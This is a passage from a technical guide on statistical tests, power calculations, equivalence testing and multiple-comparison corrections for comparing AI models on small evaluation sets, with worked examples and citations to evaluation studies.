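At the 0.05 level, four of the seven tests show a significant difference. The unpaired test does not because it ignores the pairing. The paired tests disagree because eight discordant pairs can split in only a few ways. The exact test's p-value is 0.008 for a split of 8 to 0, 0.070 for 7 to 1 and 0.29 for 6 to 2. It can therefore reject only at 8 to 0, which happens by chance in 0.8% of cases, far below the nominal 5%. The mid-p and chi-squared versions also reject at 7 to 1, which raises the false positive rate to 7% with eight discordant pairs. With seven or ten discordant pairs, the rate is only about 2%, so the average over repeated evaluations can still be below 5%.

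Even in large evaluations, the chi-squared and exact tests can give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The models' scores differed by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 by the chi-squared test and 0.054 by the exact test.

The choice of software can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. Chandrahas's evalci uses the exact version of McNemar's test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs, so it would report a p-value of 0.070 for A and B. Arawjo's evalstats uses the mid-p version and would report 0.039. Arawjo pairs the mid-p test with the Bonett-Price interval, partly because the two usually lead to the same conclusion about whether the gap could plausibly be zero. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both the exact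 and the continuity-corrected versions because they are too conservative. Mid-p with a Bonett-Price interval seems a sensible default for pass/fail scores, though an evaluator who needs a guaranteed false-positive rate should use the exact test. The evaluator has to choose the test before seeing the results, because running all seven tests and reporting the smallest p-value is not a valid test.

0.039 and 0.070 represent nearly the same strength of evidence. All the paired intervals start close to zero and end near 37 points, so A is probably better, but the difference could be trivial or very large.

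### Why the two scores are not enough

None of the paired methods can be calculated from the two overall scores alone. If A passed 24 of 30 scenarios (80%) and B passed 18 (60%), the exact p-value could be anywhere from 0.031 to 0.24. It is 0.031 if A passed every scenario that B passed plus six more, which makes the split 6 to 0. It is 0.24 if the two models overlapped as little as possible, with 12 scenarios that only A passed and 6 that only B passed.

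Evaluators should therefore publish the result for every scenario. Chandrahas re-analysed the published scores of nine models but had to use an unpaired test because the results for individual questions were not public. As a result, he could only put an upper limit on how many neighbouring ranks were statistically indistinguishable.

### Ten graded differences

McNemar's test does not apply to partial credit, or to pass rates averaged over several runs, because the differences are then fractions. Suppose that two models attempt ten scenarios with scores from 0 to 1, and that the paired differences are

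0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2

The paired differences have a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.221, so the standard error of the mean is 0.221/√10 = 0.07. For the *paired t-test*, t = 0.17/0.07 = 2.43 with 9 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.038 and a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.33. With only ten scenarios, the normal approximation would give a p-value of 0.015, less than half the t-test's.

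The *sign-flip permutation test* does not require the differences to follow a bell curve. If the scores don't depend on which model produced them, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The analyst goes through every combination of signs and counts how many give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total. One of the ten differences is zero, and flipping its sign changes nothing, so there are 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations to check.

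The count is short enough to do by hand. In tenths, the nine sizes are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 23. The real total is 17, because differences worth 3 tenths are negative. A total of 17 or more requires the negative differences to add up to 3 or less:

- 0 tenths: 1 way, with no negative differences
- 1 tenth: 2 ways
- 2 tenths: 4 ways (one of the three 2s, or both 1s)
- 3 tenths: 8 ways (one of the two 3s, or a 1 with a 2)

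That makes 15 combinations. Another 15 give −17 or less, so the p-value is 30/512 = 0.059. With more scenarios, a computer can draw sign combinations at random. Chandrahas's library tries every combination for up to 12 scenarios and samples beyond that. For pass/fail scores, the sign-flip test is identical to the exact McNemar test.

The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* does the same with ranks instead of sizes. The analyst drops the zero difference, ranks the others by size and gives tied ones their average rank. The two differences of size 0.1 get rank 1.5, the three of 0.2 get 4, the two of 0.3 get 6.5, and the last two get 8 and 9. The ranks of the negative differences, 1.5 and 4, add up to 5.5. The negative ranks add up to 5.5 or less in 13 of the 512 sign combinations, and the positive ranks do in another 13, so the p-value is 26/512 = 0.051. Many programs use a normal approximation when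 there are ties, which would give 0.043, or 0.049 with a continuity correction.

The *sign test* uses only the sign of each difference. Seven of the nine non-zero differences are positive, and the probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is 0.18 in nine fair coin tosses.

| Test | What it uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired normal approximation | mean and standard error | 0.015 |
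| Paired t-test | mean and standard error | 0.038 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank, exact | signs and ranks | 0.051 |
| Sign-flip permutation | signs and sizes | 0.059 |
| Sign test | signs only | 0.18 |

Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test for graded scores, with a t-interval on the logit scale for continuous ones. Differences range from −1 to 1, so one way to apply that interval is to first rescale each difference d to between 0 and 1 using (d + 1)/2. For the ten differences, this gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.32, almost the same as the ordinary t-interval, because the average difference is far from both −1 and 1.

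As with a single model's score, the analyst should average repeated runs of a scenario before taking the difference. *AgentRewind* (2026) compares an agent method with three alternatives on 82 tasks, using the Wilcoxon test with one difference per task. It also reports how many differences were not zero, so readers can see how much data the test actually used.

### What each test assumes

The five tests have different null hypotheses. The t-test's is that the average difference over the super-population is zero, and the sign test's is that positive and negative differences are equally common. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses the sign test for its partial-credit scores because the study's hypothesis, fixed in advance, was about how often one set-up did better, not by how much. The study also notes that the sign test does not require the differences to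 be symmetric.

The Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests require symmetry to support a conclusion about the super-population: positive and negative differences of each size must be equally common, so +0.2 must occur as often as −0.2. For pass/fail scores, this follows from equal population means, since the only non-zero differences are +1 and −1. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proves that, for independent random scenarios, the one-sided exact test does not exceed its nominal false-positive rate when the true gap is zero or negative, regardless of the number of discordant pairs.

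Differences between graded scores can be far from symmetric. Suppose that A scores 0.1 higher than B on 90% of scenarios but 0.9 lower on the other 10%, where A makes a disastrous mistake. The average difference is zero. With ten random scenarios, there is a 35% chance that none of them triggers the mistake. All ten differences are then +0.1, and the sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests both give a p-value of 0.002 in A's favour. The t-test would fail too, because the differences would show almost no variation. The same problem arises in scoring a single model when the sampled scenarios miss a rare failure.

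The sign-flip test can also work without a random sample of scenarios, which makes it useful for hand-written evaluations. It then assumes *exchangeability*, which means that on every scenario, swapping the two models' scores would give an equally likely result. This is true if, on each scenario, both models have the same chance of getting each score, and their runs are independent. The randomness comes from the runs, so it does not matter how the scenarios were chosen. A small p-value is evidence that the models behave differently on at least some of these scenarios, but it is not evidence about other scenarios.

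This reasoning depends on variation between runs. If each model always gives the same answer to a given scenario, a single discordant pair proves that the models differ on that scenario, and the gap on the fixed set is known exactly. As Kotawala notes, that gap needs no test, and a p-value is useful only for a claim about the wider population of scenarios.

Variants of one template tend to favour the same model, so clustered scenarios are not exchangeable when their signs are flipped separately. The analyst can instead flip the signs of a whole cluster together. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this for 136 software-deployment tasks in 14 families, which allows 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 sign combinations. Gemini-3.6-Flash solved 75.0% of the tasks, and its lead over the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite had a p-value of 0.0015, equivalent to 24 of those combinations. Its lead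 over Claude-Sonnet-5, which solved 72.8%, had a p-value of 0.59. *Same Model, Different Harness* uses a cruder check, averaging the differences within each code repository and applying the sign test to those averages.

### The smallest possible p-value

An exact test has a minimum p-value that depends only on the number of discordant pairs. If all m of them favour the same model, the two-sided p-value is

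2 × (1/2)<sup>m</sup> = 2<sup>1−m</sup>

No other split can give a smaller value. The same limit applies to the sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests, where m is the number of non-zero differences.

| Discordant pairs, all one way | Exact | Mid-p | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

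With fewer than six discordant pairs, the exact test cannot be significant at the 0.05 level. This seriously limits safety evaluations, where failures are often rare. If A never misbehaves in 30 scenarios and B misbehaves in five, the gap is 17 percentage points and every discordant pair favours A, but the exact p-value is 0.063. With more discordant pairs, the result can be significant even if a few favour the other model. Splits of 8 to 1 and 10 to 2 both give a p-value of 0.039.

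When the smallest possible p-value is above 0.05, "not significant" reflects only the size of the evaluation, not anything about the models. *CogArena* (2026), which tests whether agents show known patterns of human behaviour, handles this well in its tests of a proportion against chance. It calculates the smallest p-value that the data could give and, if even a perfect result could not get below 0.05, reports the pattern as untestable instead of scoring it zero.

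A p-value exactly at the minimum also needs careful interpretation. *StatABench* (2026) compares two models with a Wilcoxon test on seven paired scores and reports a p-value of 0.016 as evidence that its automated grader can distinguish them. All seven scores favour the same model, which always gives this p-value (2<sup>1−7</sup>), however small the differences are. The scores are different quality ratings averaged over the same three tasks, so they are unlikely to be independent. If the tasks were the unit of analysis, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.25.

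### The Bayesian paired model

Researchers often want to know the probability that model A is better than model B. A Bayesian analysis can provide this if the analyst accepts a prior, but a p-value can't.

Bowyer and colleagues' model for paired pass/fail results has three unknowns: the population means θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>, and a correlation ρ. Under the prior, all values of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, as are all values of ρ from −1 to 1. Each scenario has a hidden pair of numbers, a and b, drawn from two bell curves with correlation ρ. A passes if a is above zero, and B passes if b is. The centres of the bell curves are set so that A passes with probability θ<sub>A</sub> and B with probability θ<sub>B</sub>. When ρ is high, A and B tend to pass and fail the same scenarios.

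There is no simple formula for the posterior, so a computer approximates it by importance sampling:

1. Draw 10,000 combinations of θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub> and ρ from the prior.
2. For each combination, calculate the probabilities of the four possible outcomes of a scenario: both pass, only A passes, only B passes, both fail.
3. Weight the combination by the probability of the observed results. For the 30-scenario table, this weight is P<sub>both</sub><sup>17</sup> × P<sub>A only</sub><sup>7</sup> × P<sub>B only</sub> × P<sub>neither</sub><sup>5</sup>.
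4. Draw 10,000 combinations again from this list, with repeats allowed, in proportion to the weights.

The interval for the gap is the middle 95% of the θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub> values across the redrawn combinations. The probability that A is better is the share of those combinations in which θ<sub>A</sub> is larger than θ<sub>B</sub>.

A simpler paired model can be calculated by hand. Its prior treats every set of the four outcome probabilities as equally plausible. Given the results for A and B, the share of discordant scenarios that favour A has a Beta(8, 2) posterior. The probability that this share is above one half, and therefore that A has the higher population mean, is 98.0%. With this prior, the remaining 2.0% is always exactly half the two-sided mid-p value, which is one reason to find mid-p reasonable. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly 1 to 35 points, and the probability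 that A is at least 10 points better is about 80%. An unpaired Bayesian analysis, with a separate uniform prior for each model, would give a probability of only about 95% that A is better.

These statements are easier to use in a decision than a p-value, but they depend on the prior. Under Bowyer and colleagues' prior, the expected gap between two models before any testing is 33 points, and the probability that they are within 5 points of each other is less than 10%. This may be reasonable for two unrelated models, but it gives far too much probability to large gaps between two versions of the same model, and 30 scenarios provide too little data to outweigh the prior. An evaluator who expected the versions to be close would choose a prior concentrated on small gaps and would get a smaller estimated gap from the same table.

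## Calculating what a few dozen scenarios can detect

Before paying for any runs, an evaluator can calculate the smallest gap between two models that the planned evaluation could detect. To do this, the evaluator needs a rough estimate of how much the scores will vary, which can come from earlier results on similar scenarios. With a few dozen scenarios, the smallest detectable gap is usually much larger than the gaps people care about.

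### Miller's sample-size formula

Suppose A's population mean is higher than B's by δ. Over repeated evaluations, the observed gap follows a bell curve centred on δ, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. An observed gap is significant at the 0.05 level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, 80% of the bell curve must lie beyond that cut-off, which requires δ to be 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, or 2.80 standard errors from zero.

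Miller writes out the paired standard error and solves for the number of scenarios:

n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/K<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/K<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

- δ is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that the evaluator wants to be able to find.
- α is the significance level. For 0.05, z<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96.
- β is the probability of missing a true gap of δ, so the power is 1 − β. For 80% power, z<sub>β</sub> is 0.84.
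- ω² is the variance, across scenarios, of the difference between the two models' scenario means. It equals Var(x<sub>A</sub>) + Var(x<sub>B</sub>) − 2 Cov(x<sub>A</sub>, x<sub>B</sub>), so it is small if both models find the same scenarios hard.
- σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the within-scenario variances, and K<sub>A</sub> and K<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of runs per scenario.

If the number of scenarios is already fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable effect:

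δ = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>) × √( (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/K<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/K<sub>B</sub>) / n )

Kotawala describes Miller's formula as one for unpaired comparisons. That is a mistake, because the covariance in ω² is exactly what pairing contributes.

Miller's first example assumes that scores don't vary between runs and that ω² is 1/9, so detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power takes 969 questions. But he got 1/9 by making a mistake about the effect of pairing. His stated correlation of 0.5 gives an ω² of 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 questions; an ω² of 1/9 would need a correlation of 1/3. His second example has 198 questions and adds a variance of 1/6 between runs of the same question for each model. Increasing the number of runs per question from 1 to 10 reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

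### The same assumptions with 30 scenarios

| Runs per scenario | Minimum detectable effect, ω² = 1/9 | Minimum detectable effect, ω² = 1/12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 points | 33 points |
| 2 | 27 points | 26 points |
| 5 | 22 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 19 points | 17 points |
| Unlimited | 17 points | 15 points |

With one run of each scenario, a 30-scenario evaluation can reliably detect only a gap of about 34 points, such as 40% versus 74%. Ten runs per scenario reduce the detectable gap to 19 points. With ω² = 1/9, it can't fall below 17 points however many runs are added, because more runs don't reduce the error from sampling only 30 scenarios. The detectable gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scenarios, so halving it takes four times as many. To detect a gap of 10 points, the evaluator would need about 350 scenarios with one run each, or about 114 with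 ten.

These figures assume that the two models often disagree. For single pass/fail runs, the variance of the paired difference is the share of discordant pairs minus the square of the gap in pass rates. Miller's assumptions imply that more than 40% of pairs are discordant, but in the invented example only 8 of 30 were. At that lower rate, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 24 points.

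However, the normal approximation is too optimistic here. If 27% of scenarios are discordant on average and the true gap is 24 points, the exact McNemar test has only about 66% power. Reaching 80% power would require a gap of about 26 points, so nearly every disagreement would have to favour the same model.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) distinguishes the smallest observed gap that can be significant from the true gap that an evaluator can expect to detect. An exact test needs at least six discordant pairs, so the observed gap must be at least 6/n with n scenarios. That is 12.5 percentage points for the paper's 48 SWE-bench tasks and 20 points for 30 scenarios. But agents often succeed on different tasks, and in simulations of the 48 tasks with the observed pattern of disagreement, 80% power required a true gap of 20.7 points.

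### Exaggerated gaps

Suppose A is really 10 points better than B, and Miller's assumptions hold with 30 scenarios and one run of each. The standard error of the gap is 12.2 points, so the observed gap is significant only if it is at least 23.9 points, which happens about 13% of the time. Any observed gap that is significant is therefore more than twice as large as the real one.

Gelman and Carlin (2014) examine this problem in *Beyond Power Calculations*, with examples from published studies in biology and psychology, and recommend calculating two quantities besides power. The *Type S error rate* is the share of significant results that have the wrong sign, and the *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The table applies these definitions to 30 scenarios with one run each.

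| True gap | Power | Significant results that favour the worse model | Average size of a significant gap | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | 13% | 29 points | 5.8 |
| 10 points | 13% | 2% | 30 points | 3.0 |
| 20 points | 38% | under 0.1% | 32 points | 1.6 |
| 34 points | 80% | almost none | 38 points | 1.1 |

The average significant gap is close to 30 points whether the true gap is 5 or 20, so the size of a significant gap is weak evidence of how much better A is. For a true gap of 10 points, running each scenario ten times would raise the power to 30% and lower the exaggeration ratio to 1.8. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%.

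A large sample does not prevent this if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the others 48%, a significant difference. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under one percentage point. Even if the true difference were one percentage point, significant estimates from a study of this size would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

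The assumed true effect in these calculations has to come from outside the data, for instance from the gaps between earlier versions of a model. Using the observed gap is circular, because a result that is only just significant will always have an estimated power of about 50%, whatever the true effect is. Kotawala warns against using such estimates to argue that a ranking is true or false, but does use the observed gap to calculate how many scenarios an evaluation would need to detect a gap of that size. A and B would need 46 scenarios. If the observed 20-point gap is an overestimate and the true gap is 10 points, they would need about 200.

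Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, describes a preprint in which he and his colleagues argue that Type S and M errors don't help in designing or interpreting studies. They consider the concept of a Type S error incoherent, and would rather teach researchers about critical effect sizes, the smallest observed effects that could be significant. Gelman replied on the same page that the calculations are meant for understanding what happens when people select results for significance, and that he rarely selects results this way in his own work.

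For a small evaluation, both approaches lead to much the same warning. The critical effect size here is 24 points, and calculating it doesn't require guessing the true gap. An evaluator who knows that plausible gaps are about 10 points can conclude that any significant result, which must be at least 24 points, will exaggerate the true gap. Evaluators can avoid this selection by publishing every gap with its interval, significant or not. The published gaps would then not be too large on average.

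*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of methods for getting agents to catch their own errors, reports the power of its own 60-task comparisons. In the best case, where a method truly improved 5% of tasks and made none worse, a comparison would give a significant result only about 7.9% of the time, and 80% power would require 157 tasks. The paper calls effects below 10 points "unreachable" because a significant result requires a gap of at least six of the 60 tasks, or 10%. That limit applies to the observed gap, so a true gap of 5 points can still produce a significant result if the observed gap is, by chance, at least twice as large.

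### Ceilings and floors

Two models that each pass 28 of 30 scenarios have two failures each, so their results differ on at most four scenarios. An exact test cannot detect a difference between them, and could not even if all four differing results favoured the same model.

The limit applies well before both models are near 100%. For A to be significantly better than B in the exact test, A must pass at least six scenarios that B fails. If B passes 25 of the 30 (83%), no model can be significantly better, even with a perfect score. The same limit applies at the bottom of the scale, where a model that passes five scenarios is not significantly better than one that passes none.

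Suppose one model passes 95% of the super-population and another passes all of it. With 30 scenarios, the chance that the weaker model fails at least six is 0.3%. An evaluator would need 157 scenarios, as in the previous example, to have 80% power. On AssistantBench, a set of 33 tasks for web agents, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* found that the best and worst agents were 15.2 points apart. The smallest gap that could be significant was 18.2 points, so no pair of agents could differ significantly.

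Safety evaluations often have this problem at the low end, because misbehaviour is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated the power of eight safety test suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% with 250 prompts to 59.3% with 2,100. A two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model to reach 80% power if each model had a separate set. With 30 scenarios per model at these harm rates, neither model would misbehave in about 64% of comparisons.

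According to the paper, setting an upper bound on one model's harm rate is easier than comparing two models, so a suite too small for the comparison may still be large enough for the bound. An evaluator who observes no harm in 30 scenarios for each model can report the 9.5% upper bound for both but should not rank them.

Running each scenario more times or scoring it on a finer scale may reveal differences that one pass/fail result per scenario would miss. If both models really can handle every scenario in the set, the evaluator needs harder ones.

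### Showing that a new version is no worse

Developers often want to show that a change did no harm, for example that a new model version is as safe as the old one or that a cheaper version works as well. A non-significant difference does not show this, because with few enough scenarios almost every comparison is non-significant. Treating non-significance as proof of equality would therefore reward developers for testing less.

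For an equivalence test, the evaluator first chooses a margin m, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least m in either direction, rather than that it is zero, and the evaluator can claim equivalence only by rejecting it. The usual method is *two one-sided tests* (TOST), which test whether the gap is above −m and whether it is below +m, each at the 0.05 level. Both must be significant, which is the same as the 90% confidence interval for the gap lying entirely between −m and +m.

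A *non-inferiority test* uses only the first of these tests. It suits the claim "no worse than before", which still holds if the new version is better. To support this claim, the lower limit of the 90% interval has to be above −m.

The evaluator should base the margin on what matters in use and has to fix it before seeing the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 points for comparing eight models that had near-perfect scores, because the next group was 30 to 48 points away and a 5-point difference among the eight would hardly affect anybody's choice.

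With a large enough evaluation, a gap can be both statistically significant and small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models did equally well in the two languages, using 900 matched puzzles per model and an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 models passed the equivalence test. Four of them also had a statistically significant difference between languages, of at most 4.8 points.

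### The margins that 30 scenarios support

Suppose that an old and a new version of a model both pass 24 of 30 scenarios and disagree on four, two in each direction. The gap is zero and McNemar's p-value is 1, but this doesn't prove that nothing has changed. The 90% Bonett-Price interval is −12.6 to +12.6 points, so the evaluator could claim non-inferiority only with a margin larger than 12.6 points.

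Even if the versions agreed on all 30 scenarios, the new one could still fail where the old one passes on up to 9.5% of the super-population, by the same calculation as for a model with no observed failures. (The Bonett-Price limit would be 7.3 points, but a version that had become worse on 7.3% of scenarios would show no change on 30 scenarios about 10% of the time, twice the allowed 5%.) With 30 scenarios, the new version can therefore meet a 5-point margin only if it does visibly better than the old one.

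Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of scenarios. It concerns compressed models, whose developers store the numbers inside them less precisely to make them cheaper to run. If the versions disagree on a share p<sub>d</sub> of scenarios and their true gap is zero, then

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × p<sub>d</sub> / m²

This formula is correct for non-inferiority with 80% power. Singh also uses it for two-sided equivalence, where it gives only about 60% power because the confidence interval can cross either margin. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 restores 80% power. The table uses the median disagreement rate of 12% that Singh found across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals.

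| Margin | Scenarios for non-inferiority | Scenarios for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 5 points | 297 | 412 |
| 10 points | 75 | 103 |

With 30 scenarios, the margin would have to be about 16 points for non-inferiority and 19 for equivalence. Under a 16-point margin, a model whose pass rate fell from 90% to 75% would count as "no worse", which few users would accept. If the new version really is slightly worse, the evaluator needs more scenarios than the table shows, because the true gap is closer to the margin and harder to distinguish from it.

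The number of scenarios needed depends on how often the versions disagree, and versions with nearly equal scores can still disagree often. In one of Singh's experiments, two ways of compressing the same model gave scores only 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths problems. But one version alone was right on 9.1% of the problems, and the other alone was right on 8.5%. Showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems by Singh's formula, or about 3,780 with the correction. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of them.

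An evaluator who cannot justify a particular margin can report the smallest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, does this instead of choosing a margin and giving a verdict. For the two versions above, the evaluator would report that the data rule out a difference of more than 12.6 points. That would be more useful than "no significant difference" because it would show readers how weak the evidence is.

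### Several models at once

K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing every pair of eight models takes 28 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one false positive is likely. The probability of at least one false positive is called the *family-wise error rate*. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected tests on the six pairs produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of the evaluations. The rate would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but tests that share a model tend to produce false positives together.

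Under Miller's assumptions, with 30 scenarios and one run, the highest and lowest scores of eight equally good models would differ by about 25 points on average. That is more than the 24 points needed for significance in a single planned comparison. The top score would be about 12 points too high on average. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and proposes adjusting leaderboard scores for it. The winner's score is too high because it was selected for being high, and significant gaps are too large for the same reason.

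The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 28 pairs of models, it becomes 0.05/28 = 0.0018. Ten discordant pairs that all favour one model give an exact p-value of 0.00195, which is slightly too high, so a significant difference requires at least 11 discordant pairs. With 30 scenarios, that is an observed gap of at least 37 points, and the weaker model can have passed at most 19 scenarios. In Miller's formula, 1.96 becomes about 3.12, which raises the minimum detectable effect with one run from 34 points to 48.

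*Holm's method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni's with a little more power. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The first significant result still requires 11 discordant pairs, as it does under Bonferroni. After three significant comparisons, the cut-off is 0.05/25 = 0.002, and ten discordant pairs are enough.

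*Shaffer's method* relaxes the cut-off faster by using the logical links between the null hypotheses. If two of the eight models differ, a third cannot be equal to both, so some of the other 27 null hypotheses must also be false. At most 21 can be true, which happens if seven models are equal and one is different. The second cut-off is therefore 0.05/21, and ten discordant pairs are enough once one comparison is significant.

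Unlike these corrections, step-down resampling methods use the correlation between the tests. In the *Romano-Wolf* version, the computer resamples whole scenarios with all the models' scores, shifts every pair's results so that the average gap is zero, and records the largest of the 28 test statistics. Thousands of repeats give the distribution of the largest statistic by chance, and a pair passes if its real statistic exceeds the 95th percentile. The computer then removes the pairs that passed and repeats the process for the rest, with a lower cut-off. The *Westfall-Young* version instead shuffles the scores among the models within each scenario.

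Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more scenarios and Shaffer's method for fewer. Shaffer's method is also recommended for pass/fail data if any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures, which rules out Romano-Wolf for most safety evaluations with few failures. The choice of method made little difference in Arawjo's simulations with continuous scores. The best model was significantly better than every other in 39.3% of cases with Bonferroni, 40.5% with Holm, 41.6% with Shaffer and 41.5% with Romano-Wolf.

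Confidence intervals need widening too, and Arawjo recommends the *Šidák correction* for this. It gives each of the 28 intervals a confidence level of 0.95<sup>1/28</sup>, or 99.8%. If A and B were two of eight models, the Bonett-Price interval for their gap would widen from [0.5, 37] to [−10, 48] points.

Mandujano Reyes proposes analysing all the models together before looking at any pair. The score of model m on scenario i is

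s<sub>im</sub> = μ + a<sub>m</sub> + q<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>im</sub>

where μ is the overall average, a<sub>m</sub> is how far model m is above or below it, q<sub>i</sub> is a random effect for how easy the scenario is for every model, and e<sub>im</sub> is what remains. An F-test then compares the variation between the models' averages with the remaining variation. If it is significant, at least one model differs from the others, and corrected pairwise tests can look for which. With two models, the F statistic is exactly the square of the paired t statistic. For scenarios in clusters, the model gets a second random effect for each cluster.

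NIST's mixed model uses log odds, but this one uses the scores themselves, so it is only an approximation for pass/fail results. Mandujano Reyes advises checking it with the Friedman test, which ranks the AI models within each scenario.

Mandujano Reyes applied the method to six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The F-test gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for a version that ignored which questions the models shared. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction and three after Bonferroni or Holm. The first attempt at the mixed model included a random effect for each subject but none for each question. Omitting the question effect lost most of the benefit of pairing, and the standard error of the gap between two models was 1.57 points instead of 1.30.

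With 30 scenarios, planning fewer comparisons probably helps more than any choice of correction. An evaluator who compares seven new models only with the current one runs seven tests instead of 28. Each pair then needs nine discordant scenarios, all favoring the same model, to show a significant difference. Six are enough for a single comparison chosen in advance.

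## Simulation studies of intervals and tests

Different methods gave different intervals for models A and B on the same 30 scenarios, and their p-values fell on both sides of 0.05. Real results can't show which method is right, because nobody knows the model's population mean. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the population mean and can count how often each method's interval contains it. Bowyer and colleagues, Arawjo, and Kotawala each ran such simulations for AI evaluations.

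### How a coverage simulation works

A coverage simulation has four steps:

1. Choose a true value, such as a pass rate of 95%.
2. Let a computer generate an artificial evaluation from it, such as 30 random passes and failures.
3. Calculate an interval from those results with each method.
4. Repeat this many times and count the share of intervals that contain the true value.

That share estimates the method's coverage. To study a test, the researcher gives two artificial models the same population mean and counts how often the test finds a significant difference, which estimates the false-positive rate. If the means differ, this frequency estimates the test's power. More repeats make these estimates more precise. An estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points after 300 artificial evaluations and 0.5 percentage points after 2,000.

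For a single pass/fail score, exact calculation can replace simulation. An evaluation with 30 scenarios has only 31 possible scores, and the binomial formula gives the probability of each. The exact coverage of a 95% interval is the total probability of the scores whose interval contains the true pass rate.

| True pass rate | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Clopper-Pearson |
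|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 80% | 94.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| 95% | 78.2% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| 98% | 45.4% | 97.8% | 88.0% | 97.8% |

At a true pass rate of 50%, the four methods perform equally well. At 98%, more than half of evaluations have no failures, and the normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width at 100%. The Bayesian interval also does fairly badly at 98%, because after two failures its upper limit is just below the true rate. A single coverage figure for a method is an average over true pass rates like these, so it depends on which rates the researcher chose.

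### Pass/fail scores for one model

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates uniformly at random from 0 to 1. For each one, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total. They calculated intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and plotted the coverage. The coverage of the normal approximation and the bootstrap fell well below the stated level when there were few questions. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level, and Clopper-Pearson was above it.

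The average coverage of the normal approximation in this design can also be calculated exactly. If all pass rates are equally likely, so are all numbers of passes from 0 to n. A fraction 2/(n + 1) of the datasets therefore contains only passes or only failures, and for these datasets the interval has zero width.

| Questions | Datasets with all scores equal | Average coverage of the 95% normal approximation |
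|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 77% |
| 30 | 6% | 87% |
| 100 | 2% | 92% |

Arawjo used 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 points of 0% or 100%, and generated 2,000 datasets of each size at each rate. Arawjo also drew random subsamples from real benchmark results and treated the model's score on the full benchmark as the true value. These results included published results for 15 model-benchmark pairs and results from six models that Arawjo ran on nine benchmarks.

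| Method | Simulated, 15 scenarios | Simulated, 30 | Simulated, 100 | Real, 15 | Real, 30 | Real, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 80.3% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 90.7% | 94.9% |
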